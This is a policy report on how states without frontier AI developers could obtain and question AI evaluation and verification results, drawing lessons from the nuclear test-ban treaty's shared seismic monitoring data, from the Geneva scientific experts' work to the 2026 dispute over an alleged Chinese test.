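# Giving states without frontier AI developers meaningful access to AI evaluation and verification results

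## Which governments cannot test frontier AI themselves, and what would they need to see?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these models, and people in most countries use them. A few government bodies test some of the models before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Other governments learn the results second-hand or not at all. An unsolved problem in AI governance is how to give these governments test results, and eventually evidence that states and companies are keeping their AI agreements, in a form they can understand, check and act on.

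### States outside the frontier

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a jurisdiction as having a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold in Californian law. By 30 July 2026, none of the twenty jurisdictions it maps, which include Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the European Union, had such a developer. France and Canada are the borderline cases, since Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models, but the estimated computing used by each is below the threshold.

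The United Kingdom is also on that list, although its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. A non-frontier state hosts no developer of frontier models and also cannot run full evaluations of them on its own. The UK meets only the first condition.

A country's income is a poor guide to whether its government can test frontier AI. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published records of three joint testing exercises by the ten-member international network of government AI institutes. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them, while Singapore helped lead the exercises and ran models itself. The records don't show whether Canada chose not to run models.

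Governments that build no frontier models still have reasons to want evaluation results. A model acquires its dangerous abilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them, so hospitals in Lima and London that buy the same assistant may get the same weaknesses. An attacker can also use a model in one country against a network in another. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) argues that poorer states have more to lose. Many of them depend partly on labour that AI could replace, including office work outsourced by richer countries, and many have recurring armed conflict and weak institutions. The paper gives reasons to monitor these risks closely, but most of its argument is a forecast about systems expected five to ten years after its publication.

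Language is a more immediate reason. Adan and colleagues report that in a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A reassuring result in English may therefore be less useful to the Kenyan government than to the British one. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, raised a more general concern in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. He pointed to "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps" in global risk management, and tied AI safety in the Global South to the readiness of institutions.

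### Evaluation results and verification results

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. It produces results such as "this model can do X under these test conditions". Verification checks whether a state or company is keeping a rule it has agreed to, with results such as "this actor kept rule Y".

The test conditions are part of an evaluation result, so anyone who repeats the result without them is making a different claim. In the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI states that it disabled the two OpenAI models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect performance where the safeguards are on, as in public use.

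A verification result concerns what someone did, and they often have a motive to hide it. Suppose a treaty forbade the release of any model that could break into a power grid unaided. An evaluation could establish that a particular model cannot do so. Inspectors would still have to show that the company released the same model they had tested and was not running an undeclared one elsewhere. The reliability of a finding of "no violation" depends on how thoroughly they searched.

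Schwab and colleagues use "verification" broadly to mean checking any claim about a model, including certificates and audits. The narrower meaning is close to the one in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which describes processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules.

No binding international agreement on AI yet produces verification results. Scher and Thiergart judged that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, and suggested that physical inspection of data centres could often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) builds on a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and breaks verification into subgoals. When some kinds of finding are ambiguous, IAEA inspectors commonly repeat the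 facility's inventory, which is slow and expensive. Governments that receive AI verification results should likewise expect some of them to be unclear.

### What a full evaluation takes

AISI described what it needs in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, when AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. It asks for pre-release access to both the public version of the model and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further on material it chooses. Without this access, testers may struggle to tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to. AISI also wants regular conversations with the developer's staff who know the model best.

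Only the developer of a closed model can grant access to it before release or to its internal workings. In an essay from Brookings, the Washington think tank, Sienka Dounia, an African researcher in AI safety, described meeting scepticism when asking companies for access to models. None of the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied documents access to the internal workings of a proprietary system. None documents access to a model before its release either, so their findings came after the company had decided to release it.

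Testing also requires people who know enough about network intrusion or virology to write realistic tasks, set the rules for grading them, and try to get around the model's safeguards through prompting. Because the testing window is short, AISI designs and reviews its experiments, and even drafts the report, before it receives the model. It also needs somewhere secure to work, since its staff handle company secrets and information on how to misuse the models. AISI divides its staff into groups that see only what they need, and it uses code names for the companies and for each exercise.

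AISI sorts its tests by how long they take. Automated tests need a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests with some manual work take one to two weeks. The deepest assessments, which involve full expert probing and sometimes trials that measure whether the model helps people do better at a harmful task, can last several weeks. Evaluators often get less time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

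Computing can be the smallest cost of an evaluation. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), AISI reported on its hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve runs at the median price would cost roughly $2,000, which almost any government could afford.

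The other things the test required were much harder to obtain. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI also had a pre-release copy of the model with the safeguards off. Four days of testing, from 10 to 13 November, were enough only because everything else was ready. A ministry with $2,000 but no agreement with OpenAI, no simulated network and nobody able to build one could not have obtained this result.

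The $168 figure is a limited guide because it is for an automated test and covers only use of the model. Trials with human participants take far more staff time. A government that wanted to run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, would also need to own or rent chips. Brookings cites a survey of data scientists on the African platform Zindi in which 1% had such chips on their premises, and puts the price of a single Nvidia A100, now an old chip, at 75% of GDP per head in Kenya.

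### Five levels of access

A government that cannot test a model itself depends on what others provide, which can be a verdict, a summary, a full report with its methods, the raw records, or a test run or rerun at the government's request. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar range in what developers disclose to outside evaluators about their internal tests, from yes-or-no assertions, through descriptions of method, to full reports and transcripts. Unlike those evaluators, a non-frontier government may never have access to the model itself.

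A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. An institute in a country that can test frontier models runs a new model against a simulated hospital group, with patient records, a pharmacy system and a link to the bank that pays the suppliers. In seven runs out of ten, the model gets from an ordinary staff account to the records server. In a non-frontier state, a health ministry runs the public hospitals, and a finance ministry supervises the banks and controls the budget.

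If the two ministries receive only the verdict, all they learn is that the model is above the institute's threshold for serious cyber risk. The health ministry can put its hospitals on alert and hold off buying the model, and the finance ministry can pass the warning to the banks. Neither knows which systems to fix, and a request for emergency money would rest entirely on the institute's reputation. If the verdict had been reassuring, they would have had nothing to act on or ask about.

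A summary adds the main numbers and test conditions. In this case, the attack succeeded in seven of ten runs, at about $200 a run, with the safeguards off. The price matters to the finance ministry because ordinary criminals can afford a $200 attack if they can get around the safeguards, and that may justify a reserve for repairs. The health ministry can see that the safeguards were off, so it can put off any conclusion about the version its doctors would use.

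Summaries can also appear to contradict each other. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that a slightly older OpenAI model made no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets". In AISI's tests, the same model broke into a hardened network in every completed run. Both results may well be right, since the testers used different targets and each decided what to call hardened. AISI also disclosed that its network had no active defenders and that a setup error had given the models extra starting access. An official who saw only the two headline results could not reconcile them.

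With the full report, the ministries in the invented case can compare the simulated network with their own. The health ministry's security staff notice that administrators on the test network needed a second login code. Their own hospitals require only a password, so the true risk is probably higher than seven in ten, and they decide to pay for login codes this year. The finance ministry's comparison suggests a lower risk, because nobody was watching the test network for intruders, while the country's large banks have staff who do so day and night. The ministry orders an exercise at the banks before spending anything.

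An analyst can check the institute's work using the raw records, which are the model's transcripts and the network's logs. The analyst might find that two of the seven successes depended on a password the builders left in a shared folder by mistake, and that in the three failures the model ran out of budget while still making progress. The finance ministry could then dispute the seven-in-ten figure before using it in a stress test for the banks. The health ministry might see the same outdated remote-access program in run after run and order its hospitals to remove it.

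A government that can request tests can get answers to its own questions. It could ask for the original test to be rerun to see whether the result holds up, provided the developer has kept the same version of the model available. It could also ask for a new test on a copy of the country's hospital network, with staff emails in the country's own language and the model's safeguards on, as they would be for its doctors. The health ministry could use the results to decide whether to buy the model and to check whether the network's login codes keep it out. The finance ministry could have the national payment system tested before approving any link to it. The model can stay on the developer's servers throughout.

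The same range applies to verification. An inspectorate could announce only that it found no violation, or it could hand over its measurements and inspect again when a member asks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that disclosure could range from a single bit to terabytes, and that each increase in clarity may leak more information. The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that monitors for nuclear explosions, sends its member states station data as well as its own analysis.

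### When access is meaningful

Access to evaluation results is meaningful when it could change a government's decision and lets the government question the result. A bare verdict may change a decision, but it gives officials nothing to question. Ten thousand pages of logs would let them ask any number of questions, but won't change a decision if nobody in the ministry can read them, so training matters too. The results also need to arrive in time. A full report can't inform the decision to buy a model for hospitals if it arrives after the hospitals have installed it.

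In the hypothetical case, meeting both conditions takes at least the full report and someone at the institute to answer questions about it. Some decisions require less: a one-line warning to install a security patch tonight is worth acting on without seeing the methods.

These governments have limited options. According to Schwab and colleagues, such governments oversee models made by companies they can neither license nor tax, and outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht, who argues that such states can do little to constrain frontier development and should concentrate on how AI is deployed at home. Even if Leicht is right, these governments still need test results, because deployment decisions, such as whether to allow a model in a hospital, depend on what the model can do.

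Adan and colleagues set a stricter standard. In their view, an independent evaluator can choose its methods, publish its findings and keep testing over time, and they conclude that access must come with control over all of this. That standard is for conducting evaluations, and a government can make good use of a result without meeting it. But their account of Kenya's part in the 2025 exercise shows how little a government can question results when it has no control over the testing. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institutes' tools scored the answers, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. If officials in Nairobi had doubted a score in Kiswahili, they would have had to raise it with the people who built the scoring tools.

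## How did the nuclear test ban give every member the same monitoring data?

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, but most of the states that signed it could not detect a distant one by themselves. The treaty entitles all members to the same data from a shared network of monitoring stations, including the original recordings. Of the five levels of access described above for AI results, a member can get the summary, the full analysis and the raw records, and can request a fresh analysis, but it cannot get a verdict from the organisation. A group of government scientists in Geneva, most of them from states without nuclear weapons, spent twenty years developing and testing the seismic data exchange that this arrangement is based on.

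### The Group of Scientific Experts

A deep underground explosion may leave no radioactive trace at the surface, so distant states have to look for its seismic waves. In the 1950s they also had to rely on what the testing states announced. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts what followed Rainier, a 1957 test in Nevada and the first underground explosion to fully contain its radioactive products. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected the signal no more than 400 km away. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording from Alaska. That figure was doubtful too, since the recording showed many signals of similar size within 24 hours, which nobody could have known without seeing it.

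States without nuclear weapons joined the technical talks with the superpowers in 1962 (Ringdal, 1987, *Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*). For the next decade their experts met only occasionally. After one such meeting in July 1973, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. Sweden and other countries pressed for a permanent group, and on 22 July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its first chairman, Ulf Ericsson of Sweden, died in 1982. Dahlman succeeded him in February 1983 and led the group until it finished its work in 1996.

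The group's third report to the Conference on Disarmament (1984) listed experts from 30 states. Four of these were recognised nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China, which took part as an observer. Another, India, had set off one nuclear explosion, in 1974. The rest included Algeria, Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico and Peru.

Scientists from states without nuclear weapons also held most of the leading posts. Frode Ringdal of Norway was the scientific secretary, an Australian coordinated the first worldwide test, and a Canadian coordinated the second. A progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986) names the ten scientists who led the group's five study groups, and only one of them, an American, came from a nuclear power. Some study groups paired leaders from opposite sides of the Cold War, such as a Canadian with an East German and a Norwegian with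 a Bulgarian.

The group wanted its system to "assist States in their national verification" of a test ban. It designed the data centres for the participating states to use, and those states would do the verifying themselves.

### Measurements and recordings

The experts divided the data into two levels. Level I consists of measurements that an analyst or a computer takes from a recording, such as a signal's arrival time, strength and frequency. Level II is mainly the waveform, the record of how the ground moved. Under the original plan, stations would report Level I data routinely and supply Level II data only on request.

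The plan suited the technology of the 1970s. Analysts read seismograms by eye every day and sent the results by telex, at about 80 bits a second. A waveform took up far more space than the few numbers that described it. According to Console, today's traffic is 36 gigabytes a day.

A government that wants to redo the analysis needs the waveforms. Ringdal divides the analysis into determining whether an event happened, where it happened, and whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. Without the waveforms, a government can still recalculate the location if it has arrival times from at least four stations, and preferably many more. But it has to trust that each analyst picked the right moment in a noisy recording and didn't overlook a weaker signal nearby.

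The difference matters most for the third question. An explosion pushes outwards evenly in all directions, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault. Both produce P waves, which pass through the earth's interior and arrive first, and surface waves, which travel along its upper layers. Earthquakes tend to produce much stronger surface waves relative to their P waves, so a government can help tell the two apart by comparing measurements of both kinds of wave. If a Level I report has no surface-wave figure, the wave may have been too weak to see, which could point to an explosion, or the analyst may not have measured it. With the waveform, the government can check for itself. It can also filter out noise or apply a method invented after the station made the recording.

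### Three worldwide tests

The first test, GSETT-1, covered seismic data from 15 October to 14 December 1984. Twenty-seven countries had signed up, and ten more expressed interest after the group appealed for wider participation, including Bolivia, Kenya, Pakistan, Thailand and Zimbabwe. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), 75 stations in 37 countries supplied data. The countries exchanged Level I measurements over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications network. Experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington combined the measurements into bulletins of seismic events and sent these back to the participants.

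Most of the measurements went out within a day, and the group judged the test very successful. But access was not equal in practice, because in several countries the telex line from the national weather office to the seismologists was too slow for all the incoming messages. These countries forwarded only some of them, for example those from the test's coordinator and from the states that hosted a data centre. Their seismologists could read the centres' bulletins but could not check them against most of the underlying measurements.

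GSETT-1 also showed that Level I data were often incomplete. An analyst at each station generally needed up to a full working day to read the measurements. A complete analysis of a large event could involve more than fifty measurements, and only 15 of the 75 stations attempted the extended set. Stations reported P waves over five times as often as the main surface-wave measurement, so for many events a distant government would have lacked a measurement it needed to tell an explosion from an earthquake.

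The group moved on to waveforms only after some delay. In March 1986 some delegations wanted its future work to take account of progress towards a treaty, while others replied that this was outside its technical responsibilities. That October Baroness Young, a British minister, told the House of Lords that the group had agreed in July on a large experiment with waveforms, known as Level II data, and that some other countries had prevented agreement at earlier meetings (Hansard, 1986). By 1988 the group was drafting a new design, for the Conference on Disarmament, under which states would rapidly exchange both waveforms and measurements.

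GSETT-2 tested that design in the spring of 1991, using 42 days of data. The group told the Conference on Disarmament (1991) that 34 countries had taken part with 60 stations, and that 27 of those countries had sent more than 80,000 waveform segments. Each country had a national data centre, though some relied on another country to run theirs or do part of the work. Canberra joined Moscow, Stockholm and Washington as the fourth international centre.

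The waveforms considerably improved the event lists, especially the depth estimates. An event tens of kilometres down must be an earthquake, because no one can place a bomb that deep. The centres' analysts also examined recordings they had requested and found several hundred signals that the stations had not reported.

The centres often differed, even though they compared their analyses daily. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins appeared in all four centres' reports, and about 60% appeared in at least three. The group left the reasons for later study. The centres had no obvious motive to mislead, and a government with only one centre's list would have had no sign of the disagreement. This seems to me the strongest evidence from the three tests that states need the recordings as well as the analysis.

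Most national centres received all the bulletins, but usually a day or two after the planned seven days, and in a few cases at least fifteen days late. About half the stations were in or around Europe, so coverage of Africa and South America was sparse. The group had not yet studied how well the data could distinguish explosions from earthquakes, a question it called crucial for states monitoring a ban.

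GSETT-3 began full operation on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty, and it replaced the four centres with one. The group had earlier wanted several equivalent centres to make the system reliable enough for everyone. A single centre is simpler to run, but states can no longer compare bulletins from different centres. States that want to check its bulletin have to produce their own from the data.

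The prototype centre was in Arlington, Virginia, and scientists from many countries helped staff it. Ringdal's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), a review of the first year from NORSAR, Norway's seismic monitoring institute, reported that 45 countries were supplying data from 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations. That year showed that one centre could collect all the seismic data expected under a treaty, analyse it on time and send out usable results.

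Recruiting countries was harder and slower than the group expected. National centres varied widely in size, equipment and skill, and Ringdal considered financial and technical help from other countries essential to recruiting new participants. Training for national staff also mattered. More than 50 countries eventually took part. The prototype ran until February 2000, by which time its bulletins listed 99,212 events, and its software then went to the permanent centre in Vienna.

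### What the treaty entitles a member to

The treaty text, which the CTBTO publishes, turned this practice into legal rights. Article IV gives all members an equal right of verification "irrespective of their technical and financial capabilities". Three of its paragraphs cover the data:

- Paragraph 9 requires the organisation to make the information it obtains through verification available to all members, provided it protects confidential information about civil and military sites.
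- Paragraph 14 requires the secretariat to store all data and reports and to make them available to every member, "both raw and processed". If a member asks, the secretariat must also share the techniques it uses to analyse them.
- Paragraph 18 gives each member a right of access to all data that reaches the International Data Centre (IDC), the organisation's analysis office in Vienna.

The duty to share techniques lets a member with the recordings repeat the centre's analysis, and then change one step to see whether the answer changes.

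A government with no seismologists can do little with recordings, so Part I of the treaty's Protocol also provides services. Under paragraph 18, members get free standard products, including lists of detected signals, bulletins of events with the uncertainty of each estimate, and summaries. A member can choose extracts, so a small office doesn't have to take everything. Under paragraph 19, a member can ask for a special study, in which experts re-examine the data to improve the estimates. Paragraph 20 covers regular deliveries and access to the archive. It also lets a member ask the centre's experts to help identify the source of a particular event, and send its own data for them to use.

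Paragraph 21 lets a member set its own screening rules. For example, a government worried about a test site across its border could ask the IDC to pick out every shallow event within 200 km of the site, including small ones that the standard rules would set aside. The centre would then apply the government's rules automatically to each bulletin, free of charge.

Paragraph 22 requires the IDC to help governments work out which data they need and develop the capacity to receive and analyse it at a national data centre. The IDC must also install a member's own software on the IDC's computers if the software calculates something the standard system does not. A country with one good seismologist and little computing power could therefore run its own method on the worldwide data.

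Members pay nothing for most of this beyond their annual contribution, which follows the United Nations scale and is small for poor countries. Free expert help is limited to "reasonable efforts", and members pay for any additional data or products outside the standard range. No clause requires governments to use what they receive, and how much they use it has depended heavily on training.

### From a monitoring station to a national data centre

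The International Monitoring System (IMS) supplies the IDC with data. Its full design has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, 11 hydroacoustic stations that detect sound in the oceans, 60 infrasound stations that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 radionuclide stations that sample the air for radioactive particles. The host states own and operate the stations under the authority of the organisation's secretariat.

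When a small underground explosion occurs in a remote region, its P waves reach several primary stations within minutes. These stations send data continuously to Vienna, either directly or through the host country's national data centre, using agreed authentication procedures to guard against tampering. Software at the IDC detects sudden changes in the background noise. When signals from several stations fit a single source, the software calculates the event's time and place and adds it to an automatic list. The IDC can also request recordings from auxiliary stations, which keep them available online.

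The automatic lists come out within hours. They contain mistakes, such as events that the software pieced together from unrelated signals, so analysts review the waveforms and correct the lists. The corrected version is the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which gives each event's location, depth and size, with uncertainties. In the current provisional operation, the centre aims to issue it within about ten days. The target is two days once the treaty is in force, and the Arlington prototype already worked to the timetable planned for that stage.

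The IDC then applies its standard screening criteria to mark events that look natural or like human activity other than a nuclear explosion, such as quarry blasting. The screened bulletin also includes numbers showing how closely each event meets the criteria. Radioactive evidence takes longer, because the wind has to carry particles or gas to a station, and a laboratory may then need to examine the sample. This evidence may never arrive if the explosion stays sealed underground, but it can show that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves alone can't do.

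The IDC sends the products a member has selected to that member's national data centre, which analyses the data for the government. The centre's analysts might notice that the new event lies near a known test site and that its depth is very uncertain. They can download the waveforms, add recordings from their own country's stations and recalculate the depth. If they are still unsure, they can ask the IDC's experts for help before briefing their ministers.

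### Why the secretariat does not judge

The IDC never declares that an event was a nuclear test. Under paragraph 18 of the Protocol, its products are "without prejudice to final judgements" about the nature of any event, and member states are responsible for those judgements. If an event remains after screening, the criteria have failed to rule out an explosion, but the event has not been classed as one.

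The rule protects the secretariat's standing with its members. States host or look after every station, and the organisation depends on them for data and money. A finding that a powerful member had broken the treaty could put both at risk and make other governments less willing to trust later bulletins. The secretariat would also be judging on partial evidence. Article IV lets states use information from their own satellites and sensors, and some governments know things that the shared network cannot detect. The disagreements in GSETT-2 are another reason for caution, since skilled analysts with good data may still produce different lists.

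The lack of a neutral finding mainly hurts governments with few experts. A ministry that cannot interpret an ambiguous bulletin may end up adopting the view of an ally with a large intelligence service, so its equal right to the data makes little difference. The lack of a finding also helps a state that has cheated. It can call the evidence inconclusive, and its friends can agree without contradicting the organisation. Governments can argue for a long time over the same recordings, as the United States and China have over the Lop Nur test site. Secretariats in some other arms control regimes do reach their own conclusions.

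The Protocol only partly closes this gap. When the IDC's experts help a member identify an event, their analysis counts as the member's own product, but every other member can see it. A small state can therefore share an expert opinion with all members without the secretariat issuing a judgement in its own name. I think the rule is reasonable for a body that needs the cooperation of the states it monitors, though it works much less well for a government that does not know what to ask.

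Under the treaty, a government that suspects a violation can ask the other state for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. It can also request an on-site inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. An Executive Council of member states decides whether the inspection goes ahead and later reviews the inspectors' factual findings, so any collective judgement also comes from governments.

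### Provisional operation and confidentiality

The treaty is not in force. According to the text on the CTBTO's website, all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear reactors must ratify it first, and some of them, including the United States and China, have not. A Preparatory Commission provisionally runs the monitoring system and sends data to the states that have signed. Much of the arrangement therefore works before the treaty legally requires it, but no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

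The treaty guarantees equal access only to governments. Under Article II, each member must keep confidential any information the organisation gives it in confidence, and use it only for its rights and duties under the treaty. A national data centre can brief its ministers on this information but can't simply publish it. The treaty does allow scientific exchange, and public earthquake agencies used the GSETT-3 bulletins to improve their catalogues. Still, a journalist or university researcher who doubts a government's account of an event has no right under the treaty to see the recordings on which that account is based.

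## Does equal access to test-ban data let states judge for themselves?

The test-ban treaty entitles every member to the recordings sent to the CTBTO in Vienna. To use them, a government needs a login, a computer that can handle the files and someone who can tell a mine blast from an earthquake. The CTBTO provides accounts and software to all its members, gives computers to some of them, and trains analysts. In a 2026 dispute over an alleged Chinese nuclear test, scientists outside the US and Chinese governments could examine the American evidence, but they could not establish what had happened.

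### Accounts, software and training

A government starts by opening a Secure Signatory Account, which gives the people it names access to the data and bulletins. It also designates a national data centre, often an existing earthquake observatory. Some countries still had no account in 2010, fourteen years after the treaty opened for signature, when the European Union agreed to fund equipment and technical help so that 29 African and eight Latin American countries could set one up.

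The CTBTO gives national centres a free software package, NDC-in-a-Box, for receiving, storing, processing and displaying the data. Its courses also teach Geotool, a program for viewing and measuring waveforms, and Web-Grape, which helps analysts work out where the air reaching a radionuclide station came from. When the IDC adopts a new method, the CTBTO tries to add it to the package so that national centres can repeat the IDC's analysis.

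The CTBTO's *Training Course on NDC Capacity Building*, a three-week course in Vienna in March 2026, covered how to get the data, process it and use SeisComP, a program that many earthquake agencies run. The CTBTO offered to pay for flights, hotels, daily expenses and insurance, so the cost should have prevented few people from attending. The entry requirements were a bigger obstacle, because a country with nobody experienced in analysing waveforms would have had nobody to send. The course was taught in English to technical staff with that experience, preferably seismologists with an advanced degree and access to data from a local network.

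The CTBTO also has an online course that people can take at any time. It starts with the treaty's history and includes basic Linux, but here too the CTBTO asks participants to have some experience of analysing this kind of data.

In exercises, centres try to work out what a made-up event was. For most analysts, this is the closest they will come to analysing a suspected nuclear test. The CTBTO has scheduled an exercise for Arabic-speaking centres from 13 to 17 December 2026. It has postponed several other autumn events until further notice, including a course on analysing hydroacoustic data and one for advanced Web-Grape users. It gave no reason in its notice. Philipp Rombach, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, reported in August that the United States had not yet paid its 2026 contribution (Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*), but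 it is unclear whether this is connected to the postponements.

In 2022 the CTBTO began a programme for states that were still making little use of the data. According to its *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*, the programme helps governments open accounts and designate centres, trains their staff, and installs computer systems, mainly in the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. The European Union and Monaco have contributed money. Recipients of the equipment include Myanmar and an earth sciences institute in Honduras.

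Figures comparing the number of accounts and centres before and after 2022 are hard to find, as are figures on how many centres regularly analyse data. The number of centres analysing data matters more, because a country can have an account that nobody has opened for a year. Attendance lists give some idea of the pace of training. A general course in 2024 took people from twelve countries, including Bolivia, Ethiopia and Yemen, and an advanced course on radioactive particles also took people from twelve. The treaty has 187 signatories, so a course of that size would have to run sixteen times to reach each of them once. Many don't need the training, but a small centre that trains only one analyst will have none if that person leaves.

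### Why earthquakes keep the centres open

A national data centre may never record a nuclear test. Without other work, its analysts would lose their skills, and the finance ministry would eventually question their funding. Earthquakes help with both problems because they happen every day and analysing them takes many of the same steps as analysing a suspected test. In Jamaica, the Earthquake Unit at the University of the West Indies serves as the national data centre, so people already employed to study earthquakes also provide some test-ban expertise.

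Tsunami warning greatly strengthened the case for civil uses of the data. After the December 2004 Sumatra earthquake, the IDC sent governments its first automatic list of events within two hours. The signatories then agreed to let the CTBTO pass data to tsunami warning organisations on a trial basis. Japan signed an agreement to receive this data in 2008 and had it available for warnings when the March 2011 earthquake struck. In the following weeks, 35 of the network's radionuclide stations detected material from the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant, and the CTBTO used weather models to predict where the material would go. Thailand made its own agreement on tsunami data and ratified the treaty in 2018.

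These services may be the main reason for a government that has never worried about nuclear tests to pay for a centre. But they don't fully prepare its staff to identify explosions. An earthquake agency needs to locate damaging earthquakes quickly, and it would normally ignore a tremor in a desert on another continent if it was too weak to feel. To decide whether such a tremor was an explosion, an analyst needs experience with very weak signals, as well as recordings of past explosions for comparison.

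### The North Korean tests

The network's clearest successes were in detecting nuclear tests by North Korea, which has not signed the treaty and carried out six declared tests between 2006 and 2017. About 20 stations recorded the first test, even though the network was far from complete and the yield was roughly 0.7 kilotonnes, below the one kilotonne the network was designed to detect. In 2009, 61 seismic stations recorded the second test, and in 2017 more than 100 stations recorded the sixth and largest. With that many recordings, analysts in different countries could locate an explosion independently and compare their answers.

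Radioactive evidence was less dependable. After the 2006 test, stations as far away as Canada detected radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground explosion, but no station detected any after the larger 2009 test.

North Korea also announced all six tests, so governments never had to prove from the data alone that an explosion was nuclear, which would have been difficult in 2009. A much smaller event in a country that denies having tested is harder to judge.

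### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno said that China had hidden its testing by decoupling, or setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock as seismic waves.

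Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, gave details of the alleged Chinese nuclear test on 17 February. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 km away at Lop Nur, China's main nuclear test site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. Six days later in Geneva, he was a little more cautious and called it "a probable explosion", the Star Tribune reported. He based this on a comparison with past explosions and earthquakes, and on signals that did not look like mining. The State Department estimates the yield at 10 tonnes of TNT, according to Rombach.

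The station, at Makanchi, belongs to the International Monitoring System, so other signatories were entitled to the same recording that the United States used as evidence. They did not have to rely on Yeaw's description of it. The United States may also have had secret evidence, but Yeaw declined to say when NPR asked.

Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, responded on the day of DiNanno's speech in the organization's first statement. He said the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at that time, and that more detailed analyses since then had not changed this finding. He added that the network can detect tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

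Floyd's second statement, which the CTBTO issued on 17 February, was more specific. The network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC on the day in question. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data alone could not show their cause with confidence.

The two statements are compatible. The network can detect events much smaller than 500 tonnes, as it did here, but it can identify an event as consistent with a nuclear test only from roughly 500 tonnes upward. Someone who read only the first statement could easily have concluded that nothing had happened.

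In an interview on 11 February, Li Song, China's ambassador to the UN organisations in Vienna, cited Floyd's first statement as proof that the accusation was "completely groundless". The account of the interview from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) does not mention the 500-tonne limit. China presented the statement as clearing it of testing, although the CTBTO's secretariat is not supposed to judge whether a state has tested. Li also accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, a resumption President Trump had announced the previous October.

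### What outside analysts could establish

NORSAR, the Norwegian institute, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the same time. In a press release on 19 February, which Liang quotes, it reported that the P waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Explosions tend to produce this pattern, but a natural earthquake can look similar, particularly when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

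The location is also uncertain. Yeaw placed the event at the test site, but the coordinates in Floyd's second statement are more than 100 km away, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. NORSAR could not determine the location precisely.

Rombach suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing after the explosion. A collapse would have to happen where the explosion did, but the CTBTO's coordinates for the two signals are nearly 60 km apart. Either at least one of the locations is wrong by tens of kilometres, which is quite possible with such weak signals, or the second signal had another cause.

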